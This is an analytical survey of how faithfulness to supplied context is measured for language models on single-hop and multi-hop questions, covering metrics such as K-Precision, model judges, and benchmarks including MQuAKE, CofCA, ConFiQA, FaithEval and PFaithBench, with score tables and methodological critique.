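GPT-3.5 looks more faithful on HotpotQA, the multi-hop dataset, than on Natural Questions. Its K-Precision was 16 points higher, and it was about half as likely to decline to answer when given the gold passages. Alpaca and Llama-2 also had higher K-Precision on HotpotQA, but Flan-T5 did not. When given an irrelevant passage, Flan-T5 answered 23% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 8% of Natural Questions. Some of those answers may have been guesses, since HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions.

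It would be surprising if an extra reasoning step made models more faithful, so other differences between the datasets need checking.

One is the amount of text. A HotpotQA question has two gold passages, so a response has more words to match. The researchers also ran a version in which each model read eight retrieved passages on either dataset, and scored the response against all eight. K-Precision was then:

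| Model | Natural Questions, gold | HotpotQA, gold | Natural Questions, eight retrieved | HotpotQA, eight retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 96.6 | 91.2 |
| Alpaca | 69.4 | 87.1 | 80.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 81.4 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| Llama-2 | 69.4 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 81.8 |

With equal numbers of passages, the gap disappeared for GPT-3.5, reversed slightly for Llama-2 and shrank by about two thirds for Alpaca. This would be expected if the amount of text caused much of the gap. However, the models also read different passages in the two versions, so they may have written different responses. A cleaner test would rescore the original Natural Questions responses against the gold passage plus an unrelated one. Since the responses would be the same, any increase in score would come from matching more words in the passages.

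Training on the datasets is a less likely explanation. Flan-T5 was trained on both and had no advantage on HotpotQA. Alpaca was trained on examples written by GPT-3, not directly on either dataset, and had the largest gap of the four models. Flan-T5 also tended to give short answers in the style of the references. A model that copies only a name from the passage scores close to 100% on any dataset, which leaves little room for a gap.

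The wording of the questions could also affect K-Precision. HotpotQA's crowdworkers, unlike Google's users, had seen the passages when they wrote their questions, so their questions are likely to share words with the gold passages. Chat models often repeat the question in their responses, as Alpaca did with the *Big Fish* question, and repeating those shared words raises K-Precision whether or not the response answers the question. The researchers tried a variant of K-Precision that discounts words from the question, but reported only its correlation with human ratings, not its scores on each dataset.

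Finally, real search queries sometimes have inadequate gold passages. A faithful model then has to decline, and the third test penalizes it for declining. The annotators set aside 56 of the 600 responses for this reason, but the study doesn't break the number down by dataset. If all 56 were from Natural Questions, they would be 28% of its 200 rated responses, enough to account for the whole 22-point difference in how often GPT-3.5 declined, but they would explain none of it if they were spread evenly over the three datasets.

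When the gold passage was among the eight retrieved passages and the instruction allowed abstention, GPT-3.5 declined to answer 39.0% of the time on Natural Questions and 41.2% on HotpotQA. The extra passages may have supplied answers that some of the gold passages in Natural Questions lacked, while acting mostly as distractors on HotpotQA. But these figures cover only questions where the search found the gold passage, 37% of Natural Questions and 79% of HotpotQA, so the set of questions differs from that in the earlier test.

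The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that training caused the gap and some reason to think the amount of text did. It can't separate the effects of question wording and passage quality, or show whether any real difference in faithfulness remains.

### A wrong join with a perfect score

K-Precision is particularly unreliable when the evidence is in two passages. Suppose the question is "Who was born first, Mary Shelley or Bram Stoker?" and the gold passages are:

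- "Mary Shelley was born in London in 1797."
- "Bram Stoker, the author of *Dracula*, was born in Dublin in 1847."

Suppose a model responds "Bram Stoker was born in 1797". All six words occur in the passages, so K-Precision is 6/6, or 100%. But neither passage supports the response, because 1797 is the year Shelley was born. The response "Shelley was older" follows from the passages but scores only 2/3, or 67%, because "older" does not occur in them.

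If the model had received only the Stoker passage, "1797" would have lowered its score to 83%. Adding the evidence for the second step hides the mistake. A single passage that describes two people can also hide such a mistake, but comparison questions always supply facts about at least two things that a model can mix up.

Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge that a model can easily cheat K-Precision, for instance by copying out the whole passage. They expected their test with irrelevant passages to catch this. That test would not catch the mistake about Stoker, because a model can abstain correctly when the passage is irrelevant and still combine two relevant facts wrongly.

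### Checking claims with a model judge

Researchers now usually ask another language model to judge whether the source text supports a response. The instructions in *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) follow a standard two-step method. The judge first breaks the response into separate factual claims, then checks each one against the source text, quoting the evidence if there is any. The faithfulness score is the share of claims that the source supports.

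This method correctly scores the mistake about Stoker as 0, because the response makes one claim and no text supports it. It can still reject a claim that correctly joins two facts, as in the earlier *Frankenstein* example, because the instructions require a source sentence that directly supports each claim. A judge that followed the instructions literally would accept "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" and "Mary Shelley was born in London" as two separate claims, but not the single claim that the novel's author was born in London. A model's score could therefore depend on whether it writes out its steps.

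FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) tests whether long responses stick to a supplied document. Each of its 1,719 prompts comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use nothing else. Its scoring is stricter than the claim-by-claim method, because a response fails if even one claim lacks support. A response with nine supported claims out of ten would score 90% under the claim-by-claim method and 0 on FACTS Grounding.

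A response also fails if it avoids the request. For example, a user might ask for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and be told that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this reply, but the reply fails because it gives no reasons.

When the benchmark opened, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). A second version, released in December 2025, kept the same prompts and replaced the judges. In its first results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

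The lower scores don't mean that models became less faithful. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The rates they report imply the following counts for the three original judges and the two new ones:

| Judge | Unsupported responses caught, out of 68 | Supported responses wrongly failed, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
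| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, original | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5, new | 46 | 69 |

The original judges missed most unsupported responses. The new ones catch more, but GPT-5 also rejects 27% of the responses that people considered fully supported, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejects 17%. The benchmark averages the two judges' scores, so if they made errors at these rates on every model, a model whose responses were all fully supported would score about 78%, only slightly above GPT-5.2's score. The best scores may therefore be close to the limit of what the judges can measure, though 320 responses are too few to estimate that limit precisely.

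### How good the judges are

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark for testing the judges. It has 2,000 pairs of responses, each with a question or request and a context, and the judge has to pick the better response. Judges often favor a response because of its position, so the researchers ran each pair twice with the order swapped and gave credit only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

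The best judge, OpenAI's o1, was right on 55.3% of the pairs. This average combines very different tasks. The researchers wanted judges to check first whether the model should have answered at all, then faithfulness, then completeness, and finally conciseness. These were o1's scores on the question-answering pairs:

| What separates the two responses | o1's score |
|---|---|
| One wrongly declines to answer | 96.0% |
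| One correctly declines to answer | 48.4% |
| One is more faithful | 84.4% |
| One is more complete | 48.4% |
| One is more concise | 15.3% |

So o1 was much better at recognizing a faithful answer than its average score suggests. Its main weakness here was judging abstention. When the context lacked the answer, o1 often chose a made-up response over one that correctly declined, in at least one of the two orders. MiniCheck, a small model trained to detect unsupported statements, nearly matched o1 on faithful answers, at 83.2%, but scored only 20.4% when the right choice was to decline. A judge that does well on one test of faithfulness may therefore be unsuitable for another.

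The judges also tended to do worse as contexts and responses got longer. They could therefore do worse on multi-hop datasets, which supply more text, even if each claim needs only one document.

### Support spread over several documents

Neither benchmark directly compares judgments of single-hop and multi-hop answers. FACTS Grounding can't, because its prompt writers were told to avoid logical reasoning. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, made the comparison with questions, answers and citations that they generated from a database of facts. They sorted the answers by how the citations supported them:

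- One citation supports the whole answer.
- Several citations each support a separate part.
- Several citations give facts about the same entity, and the answer has to fit all of them.
- The citations form a chain, as in a bridge question.

Judging was harder for both GPT and open-weight models when it involved several documents, but a chain of facts was not the hardest arrangement for every judge. GPT models did worse when the facts had to fit together or form a chain, while open-weight models did worse when separate citations supported separate parts of an answer.

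All the judges had trouble with partial support, which the researchers created by deleting one of the facts needed for an answer. In one example, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the citation only names Ledger as one of the film's stars. A judge that learned his role elsewhere may miss that the citation doesn't give it.

After training on examples from the dataset, most of the judges scored above 90% F1 on every category, so their weakness came partly from a lack of such training. Training also helped in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), where a small fact checker at first did much worse than large models, especially on claims that required complex reasoning. Adding 25,200 artificial multi-hop examples to its training improved it substantially, including on HoVer, a dataset of claims whose evidence is spread over several documents. *FactCG*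 (2025) also trains fact checkers on multi-hop examples.

Another approach, used in *SAFE* (2026), is to have a verifier check each step against the evidence as the model reasons. *SAFE* argues that judges are usually given only the finished output, when an unsupported name or relation may already have affected later steps. Checking each step could catch a model that takes the wrong author from the *Frankenstein* passages, but it requires the model to write its steps down.

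A judge can lower a multi-hop score by rejecting answers that combine facts correctly, or raise it by overlooking missing facts. Researchers who compare single-hop and multi-hop scores should therefore check the judge's ratings against human ratings separately for each kind of question, because good overall agreement could hide poor agreement on one kind.

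## False facts inside a chain of reasoning, from 2023

If one fact in a chain changes, the answer at the end should usually change too. Researchers first tested this on a large scale in 2023, by editing the facts stored in a model rather than the passage it read. Later datasets put the false facts into the passage. Models give the passage's answer less often on these chains than on single-hop questions, but in many of the additional failures they don't give the remembered answer either.

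### MQuAKE

Knowledge editing changes a fact stored in a model, usually by adjusting some of its internal weights. Early tests covered only the edited fact. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also tests facts that follow from it. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the model should also give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister.

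They drew chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and kept those in which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall every fact. They then changed one or more facts in each chain. One question asks for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The edits make James Watt the creator and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing:

Before: *WALL-E* → **Andrew Stanton** → **Pixar** → Emeryville

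After: *WALL-E* → **James Watt** → **University of Glasgow** → Beijing

The middle fact, that Watt worked for the university, is true and unedited, so the model has to recall it.

The dataset has 9,218 questions with invented changes and 1,868 with real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. Zhong and colleagues ran their main tests on 3,000 of the questions with invented changes. GPT-J was poor at combining facts even before editing, answering 40.5% of the multi-hop questions although it could recall every fact they required. After editing with a method called MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% of the changed facts, and for 91.3% of the questions it could recall the whole chain. But it answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions, even though it was given three wordings of each and needed to get only one right.

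The edits worked better as text than as changes to the model's weights. In a method called MeLLo, the model splits the question into steps. At each step, it answers from memory, looks up the most similar edit in a written list, and revises its answer if the two conflict. GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions correctly with MeLLo, compared with 11.8% with MEMIT and step-by-step prompting.

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, studied methods that make models more reliable at stating what they know. They used MQuAKE to test these methods' effect on faithfulness to a context, supplying the relevant edits with each question. One method, TruthX, raised Llama-2-7B's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 37.6% to 54.2%. On MQuAKE, with five worked examples in the prompt, it lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 32.5%. It also lowered accuracy,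 from 54.5% to 22.6%, when the model used MeLLo to take one step at a time, so trouble with long chains probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

MQuAKE is an imperfect test of faithfulness, though, because the edits cover only part of the chain. In one example, the supplied text names Stan Lee as the creator of the television show *WWE Velocity* and German as the official language of the United States. The question is about the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. To reach the expected answer, "German", a model needs two facts that the text doesn't supply, that Lee's wife was Joan Lee and that she was American. A model that used only the supplied text would have to abstain.

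The data also needed correcting. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 reference answers could be wrong when a model looked up edits in one list shared by all the questions. An edit meant for one question could change a fact in another question's chain, but the second question's reference answer did not reflect the change. *DeepEdit* introduced MQuAKE-2002 as a replacement, and Zhong and colleagues repaired their own subset in September 2024. Older results from a shared list therefore cannot be compared with newer ones.

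### CofCA

In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) changed the passages instead. They had a language model replace names and other key terms in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the text into Chinese and back to alter its wording. For each passage, the model also wrote a two-step, a three-step and a four-step question, with a separate question for every step, and people checked the results. For comparison, the researchers took 300 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

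GPT-4's F1 was 82.3 on HotpotQA and 62.8 on the altered two-step questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that memory had inflated the first score, but the two sets also differ in their passages and questions. They made a closer comparison by rewriting 300 HotpotQA passages. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Original passages | Terms replaced | Terms replaced and text reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 86.9 | 78.4 | 74.7 |
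| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 60.2 |

GPT-4's gap shrank from 19.5 points to 11.3. About three of the 11.3 points came from the rewording, which was not supposed to change any facts. The other eight are close to the drop in *MemoReason*, where few wrong answers repeated the real-world fact. Even the closer comparison may therefore overstate how often GPT-4 answered from memory.

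The separate questions for each step help to locate the errors. GPT-4 answered 44.3% of the altered two-step questions correctly by exact match. It got both steps right as well for 36.3%, so for the other 8.0% it reached the right answer but missed at least one step. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 31.0%, 13.3% and 17.7%. The sub-question tests of 2021 showed the same pattern, but in those tests a model might have remembered the answer. Here the answers are mostly invented, so shortcuts in the passage or the strictness of exact match are more likely causes. In 12.3% of cases, GPT-4 answered both steps correctly but got the whole question wrong, which is an example of the compositionality gap.

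### How ConFiQA builds a false chain

CofCA alters whole passages, so it doesn't control how many steps in a chain conflict with a model's memory. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built a dataset called ConFiQA that does:

1. They collected 30,295 Wikidata facts about 5,042 popular entities. They relied on popularity to make it likely that models remembered the facts.
2. They joined facts into chains of two, three or four steps.
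3. They replaced the result of one or more steps with something of the same type. If they changed only one step, the rest of the chain followed what is true of the replacement.
4. GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words for each step, and a program put in the false names.
5. GPT-4 wrote a question that named only the start of the chain.

The dataset has three subsets of 6,000 questions each:

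| Subset | Steps | False facts | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA (question answering) | 1 | 1 | Kyiv is in South America |
| MR (multi-hop reasoning) | 2–4 | 1 | The Indian film *Gully Boy* is American |
| MC (multi-conflicts) | 2–4 | Every fact | Bobby Moore was American, and Željko Komšić leads the United States |

Unlike the edits in MQuAKE, the descriptions cover every step, so a model can answer from the context alone.

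Bobby Moore captained England's football team to victory in the 1966 World Cup, and Komšić is a Bosnian politician. The question asks who is head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. A model can reach three answers without misreading or misremembering anything:

| First step | Second step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States, from the passage | Željko Komšić, from the passage | Željko Komšić |
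| United States, from the passage | Joe Biden, from memory | Joe Biden |
| United Kingdom, from memory | Charles III, from memory | Charles III |

Only the first answer is faithful. "Joe Biden" is a mixed answer, which follows the passage at one step and memory at the next. The name reflects when the researchers built the dataset, and a newer model might name a later president. There is no fourth answer, because the passage doesn't mention the British head of state. A model that relies on memory for Moore's British nationality has to rely on it for the next step too.

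A chain of false facts with $n$ steps allows up to $n-1$ mixed answers, because the model can switch from the passage to memory after any step but the last.

MR questions have no separate mixed answer. The question about *Gully Boy* asks for the currency of the film's country of origin. A model that reads that the film is American and recalls that Americans use the dollar gives the same answer as a model that reads both facts. The answer therefore shows whether the model accepted the false fact, but not whether it read or recalled the true one.

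### Answers that match neither source

Bi and colleagues tested eight models that were current in 2024. They reported how often each gave the passage's answer and how often it gave the original, true answer. Subtracting both from 100% leaves the responses that matched neither. Here are the figures for two of the models, in percent, with the memorization ratio that Longpre and colleagues introduced:

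| Model and subset | Passage's answer | Original answer | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, QA | 12.1 | 56.7 | 31.2 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o, MR | 8.1 | 48.6 | 43.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o, MC | 1.6 | 30.3 | 68.1 | 94.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, QA | 61.5 | 25.6 | 12.9 | 29.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, MR | 45.4 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 37.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, MC | 38.8 | 24.7 | 36.5 | 38.4 |

The memorization ratio rose for both models as the chains grew and the false facts multiplied, but only because it leaves out responses that match neither the original answer nor the passage's. The other columns don't suggest that either model relied more on memory. GPT-4o gave the original answer much less often on MC than on QA. Llama-2-7B gave it about a quarter of the time on every subset, while its share of passage answers fell by 23 points and its share of "neither" rose by 24.

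All eight models gave more of these "neither" responses on MC than on QA, and six of them gave fewer original answers. But memory seems to explain part of the loss in some cases. GPT-4's share of passage answers was 12.3 points lower on MR than on QA, and its share of original answers was 7.0 points higher.

The "neither" group probably contains several kinds of response. A model may have joined the facts wrongly, abstained, or used a form of the name that the scoring program didn't recognize. It may also have rejected the false answer without giving the true one, since Bi and colleagues didn't count a denial of the passage's answer as a match for it. Mixed answers also belong in this group, but they can't explain GPT-4o's 43.3% on MR, which has no separate mixed answer. They could explain some of the further 25-point rise on MC. Each MC item already records the facts that lead to an answer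 such as "Joe Biden", so researchers could count these answers separately.

Some of the passages are also confusing. The altered *Gully Boy* text still calls the film "Hindi-language" and contains the phrase "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because the program mistook "in" for an abbreviation of India. One QA passage credits the score of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to Dan Romer but later praises "Williams' music". "John Williams" still counts as an answer from memory, although the passage partly supports it. A chain with several edited descriptions has more places for such flaws than a single description.

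### What else changes with the number of steps

An MC question requires different reasoning from a QA question. Its context is also two to four times as long and has up to four false facts instead of one.

The number of false facts could produce a steep drop by itself. Suppose that a model follows the passage on each false fact with probability $f$, whatever it did on the others, and never makes a reasoning mistake. MC has equal numbers of two-step, three-step and four-step chains, so the model would give the passage's answer with probability

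$$\frac{f^2+f^3+f^4}{3}.$$

Llama-2-7B's QA score gives $f = 0.615$, which predicts 25.1% on MC, but the model scored 38.8%. GPT-4o scored 1.6%, compared with a prediction of 0.6%. All eight models scored higher than predicted, perhaps because a model that accepts one false statement is more likely to accept the next. A lower score on MC than on QA is therefore not evidence that a model is less faithful to each fact in a chain.

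This calculation doesn't explain the drop from QA to MR, since both have one false fact per question. Llama-2-7B's share of passage answers still fell from 61.5% to 45.4%. Longer contexts, harder reasoning and more editing flaws are all possible causes, and several controls would help to separate them:

- Ask each step as its own question, with the full context in place.
- Use the true version of the same context. ConFiQA includes one for each chain, and a model that fails there has a problem unrelated to the conflict.
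- Add descriptions of unrelated things to the QA contexts until they are as long as the multi-hop ones.
- Keep the chain at four steps and vary the number of false facts from one to four.
- Move a single false fact from the first step to the last, to see whether its position matters.

Studies of knowledge editing already use some of these controls. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 MQuAKE questions edited in the first step from 359 edited in the second. It reports individual scores for the edited step, the unedited step and the whole question. *PokeMQA* (2023) gives credit only if every intermediate answer matches the expected chain. This excludes correct final answers reached through wrong steps, but it works only when a model writes out its steps in a fixed format.

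Wu and colleagues tried to make the reasoning easier by putting the sub-questions in the prompt. On the two-step questions in CofCA, this raised GPT-4's exact match from 43.8 to 53.2, but its F1 only from 65.2 to 67.7. The sub-questions may therefore have helped GPT-4 match the expected wording more than they helped it find the answers.

### Prompts and preference training

Bi and colleagues also tried to make models follow the passage. One prompt presented the context as something Bob had said and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The researchers also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make one more likely relative to the other. The preferred response followed the false chain, and the rejected response followed the true one. The figures are the percentages of responses that gave the passage's answer:

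| Model | Method | QA | MR | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Basic prompt | 61.5 | 45.4 | 38.8 |
| | Bob's opinion | 77.3 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| | DPO | 92.3 | 54.3 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Basic prompt | 35.8 | 30.6 | 21.7 |
| | Bob's opinion | 32.7 | 24.0 | 13.0 |
| | DPO | 69.7 | 54.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | Basic prompt | 24.0 | 21.7 | 10.0 |
| | Bob's opinion | 58.0 | 43.3 | 31.0 |
| | DPO | 74.3 | 61.2 | 54.9 |

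The prompt about Bob more than doubled Qwen2-7B's score on QA and tripled it on MC, but lowered Llama-3-8B's scores on every subset. DPO improved scores on all three subsets and also helped a fourth model, Mistral-7B. Training on the faithful responses without the rejected ones changed scores by at most about two points.

For all four models, DPO helped most on the single-hop subset, so the gap between single-hop and multi-hop scores grew. After being trained to prefer the passage over its memory, Llama-2-7B gave the original answer to only 3.3% of QA questions and 11.3% of MR questions. It still scored 38 points lower on MR than on QA, and responses that matched neither answer accounted for 30 of those points.

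### ConFiQA scores in 2026

Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026), in *OCC-RAG*, report much higher ConFiQA scores for open models released in 2025. They also trained two small models of their own on about 3.25 million artificial examples, to answer only from the context, quote their sources and abstain when the evidence is missing. The table shows the larger of these, OCC-RAG-1.7B, beside three general-purpose models. The ConFiQA figures are averages over the three subsets, and accuracy is the percentage of responses that contain the reference answer:

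| Model | ConFiQA accuracy | Memorization ratio | HotpotQA accuracy | MuSiQue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9 | 9.2 | 68.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.0 | 11.5 | 70.9 | 49.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 8.0 | 69.6 | 51.0 |
| OCC-RAG-1.7B | 81.4 | 5.0 | 60.9 | 38.2 |

Two years earlier, Qwen2-7B had averaged 18.6% with the basic prompt. Newer models may well be more faithful, but part of the increase comes from looser scoring. One ConFiQA passage names Hikaru Nakamura as the author of *The Silmarillion*, and Llama-3-8B replied that J.R.R. Tolkien wrote it, "not Hikaru Nakamura". Savkin and colleagues would count this response as correct because it contains the false name, while Bi and colleagues excluded such denials. Different prompts could also have contributed to the increase, because the prompt about Bob changed the earlier scores so much.

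Bi and colleagues had found that larger and more advanced models tended to be less faithful, but the Qwen3 results don't show a steady decline with size. Accuracy rose from 59.7% for the smallest, 0.6-billion-parameter model to 75.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and was slightly lower for the two larger ones. Letting the models reason at length before answering raised accuracy at all six sizes.

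The averages hide any difference between single-hop and multi-hop questions, but they do allow a rough estimate of the kinds of error. With accuracy $P_c$ and memorization ratio $M_R$, the share of original answers is about

$$P_o = \frac{M_R P_c}{1-M_R}.$$

For Qwen3-32B, this gives about 9% original answers and about 19% that match neither. As in the 2024 results, a large share of the errors are not simply answers recalled from memory.

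OCC-RAG-1.7B was nine points ahead of Qwen3-32B on ConFiQA but ten points behind on HotpotQA and more than eleven behind on MuSiQue. The ability to follow a passage that contradicts memory is therefore partly separate from the ability to combine facts from ordinary passages.

### When the sources disagree with each other

Each context in ConFiQA is meant to support a single answer. Two datasets from 2026 supply evidence for both a true answer and a false one, and only the true answer counts as correct.

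Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, put the conflict in the second step of HotpotQA questions. They first asked each model the question without documents. If it answered correctly, they supplied five documents: one for the first step, one for the second, a copy of the second with a false answer, and two irrelevant ones. If it answered incorrectly, they supplied the two true documents and three irrelevant ones, so the only conflict was with the model's own mistake.

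On the questions with a false document, a model can get full marks by ignoring the documents, because the researchers chose questions it could already answer. They also instruct the model to use its own knowledge if it is confident and the documents seem unreliable. A high score therefore shows that a model finds the true answer, but not that it took the answer from the documents.

Ma and colleagues used the dataset to test a reinforcement learning method that trains more on whichever kind of conflict produces the weaker learning signal. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on HotpotQA was 37.7, compared with 26.9 with a standard method. This score combines questions with and without a false document, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting false evidence. Each model also gets its own selection of contexts, so comparisons between models are unreliable.

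Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, set text against a knowledge graph, a collection of facts stored as triples like those in Wikidata. Their dataset, ConflictQA, has 802 single-hop questions that either source can answer and 430 multi-hop questions that need both. GPT-5.1's exact-match scores were:

| Questions | False source | Without the conflict | With the conflict |
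|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | Knowledge graph | 87.3 | 32.1 |
| Single-hop | Text | 87.3 | 51.9 |
| Multi-hop | Knowledge graph | 58.1 | 33.7 |
| Multi-hop | Text | 82.8 | 55.6 |

False triples lowered GPT-5.1's score by 55 points on single-hop questions but only 24 on multi-hop ones. Its scores with the conflict were almost the same on both. The multi-hop drop was smaller because the model started from a lower score, not because it resisted false evidence better. Without a conflict, the single-hop questions had the answer in both the text and the triples, while these multi-hop questions had it only in the text. When the multi-hop answer was in the triples instead, GPT-5.1 scored 82.8.

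One multi-hop question in ConflictQA asks where the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died. The text attributes the quotation to Richard Nixon and gives Los Angeles as his place of death, while the knowledge graph correctly gives New York City. GPT-4o at first named both cities, which fairly reflects the evidence but fails exact match. When told to reason step by step, it chose Los Angeles because the text was more detailed. Nothing in the evidence shows which source is right, so a model has to remember where Nixon died or guess. ConflictQA can therefore reward a model for using its memory, which ConFiQA penalizes.

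## Withholding the evidence and expecting the model to abstain, from 2024

Researchers can remove the evidence instead of adding a false fact to the context, and see whether the model abstains. This way, they don't need to invent a believable falsehood, but they have to make sure that all the evidence is gone, which is harder when it was spread over several passages.

### FaithEval

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, built a benchmark of about 4,900 questions with three kinds of context:

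| Context | Questions | What the text contains | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | Related details but no answer | "unknown" |
| Inconsistent | 1,500 | Evidence for two different answers | "conflict" |
| Counterfactual | 1,000 | Evidence for a false answer | The false answer |

The counterfactual contexts accompany multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. According to one context, a tree branch floats because wood is magnetic. The other two kinds of context accompany questions from ten datasets, including SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

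GPT-4o made the unanswerable contexts by rewriting each original text to remove the evidence for the answer. One question asks whether more commuters in Dallas carpooled or used transit in 2009, and the rewritten text gives figures only for 2015. Three paid workers checked each context, and Ming and colleagues report over 98% agreement among them.

Of the 18 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these contexts, abstaining on 62.1%. GPT-4o abstained on 59.7%. Phi-3-medium abstained on only 7.4%, although it answered 75.8% of the questions correctly with the original contexts. Its score was low partly because the main scoring method accepted only the word "unknown". Under a looser method that also accepted phrases such as "no information", Phi-3-medium scored 25.3%. That may be too high, since the looser method also accepted "not", which occurs in many ordinary answers.

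Ming and colleagues report results by dataset rather than by number of steps, but their figures show no consistent penalty for multi-hop questions. Nine of the 18 models abstained more often on HotpotQA than on SQuAD, and the other nine abstained less often. GPT-4o abstained on 81.2% of the HotpotQA contexts, 74.8% of those from SQuAD and 72.8% of those from Natural Questions, but only 18.0% of those from SearchQA, which pairs questions with text from a search engine. The choice of dataset can therefore matter much more than the number of steps.

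These scores are for models from 2024. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) still uses the unanswerable and inconsistent contexts to test newer models, but its main results combine benchmarks into broad categories and don't give a separate FaithEval score.

### When a context is sufficient

A test of abstention needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. The rule doesn't depend on a reference answer, so a passage that supports a false answer can still be sufficient.

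For multi-hop questions, the rule lets a reader combine facts but not supply missing links. A text that states only that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It would be sufficient if it also stated that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the rule, with instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched the human labels on 93% of 115 test items. Checking only whether the reference answer appeared in the text matched them on 80.9%.

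They then applied this rater to 500 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. For HotpotQA, they retrieved five documents per question, and for MuSiQue they used the 20 paragraphs that come with each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the rater judged the context insufficient:

| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.4 | 49.5 |
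| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.3 | 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.9 | 10.1 |

Joren and colleagues believe that memory explains most of these answers, since the models could also answer many of the questions without any documents. They also list other causes. A model has a good chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question or one such as "Which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie?" It can also combine the context with something it remembers. For example, one question asks which role the star of *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context names the actress but not the role, so a model has to remember the role.

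The rater also made mistakes, and on MuSiQue it probably made many. It judged 55.4% of the contexts insufficient, although Joren and colleagues used the version of MuSiQue in which every context should contain all the evidence. Human readers score high on MuSiQue, which would be hard to explain if more than half of the contexts lacked the answer. The rater's 93% accuracy was measured on 115 items from four other datasets, so it may not hold for MuSiQue's longer chains.

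Human labels give a lower estimate of how often models are right without enough evidence. On the 52 test items that people judged insufficient, GPT-4o was right 23.1% of the time, and the four other models were right less than 10% of the time. These were different questions, chosen to be difficult, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, some of the MuSiQue contexts labeled "insufficient" probably did support the answer, and a model that found the answer there was being faithful to the passage.

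### PFaithBench

A model can score well on unanswerable questions by abstaining too often. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues released PFaithBench, which addresses this by asking each question twice, once with a sufficient context and once with an insufficient one. MuSiQue-Full had already paired contexts in this way, but only for multi-hop questions. PFaithBench has four sets of pairs:

- 762 single-hop pairs from SQuAD
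- 1,000 multi-hop pairs from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA
- 791 pairs from ConFiQA with its true passages
- 791 pairs from ConFiQA with its false passages

The prompt tells the model to use only the context and to respond "I don't know" if the context is insufficient. Another language model then labels each response as correct ($C$), wrong ($W$) or an abstention ($A$). If $y^+$ is the label with the sufficient context and $y^-$ the label with the insufficient one, the main measures are:

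$$\text{Over-answering} = P(y^- \in \{C, W\})$$

$$\text{Over-abstention} = P(y^+ = A)$$

$$\text{Leakage} = P(y^- = C)$$

$$\text{Strict score} = P(y^+ = C \text{ and } y^- = A)$$

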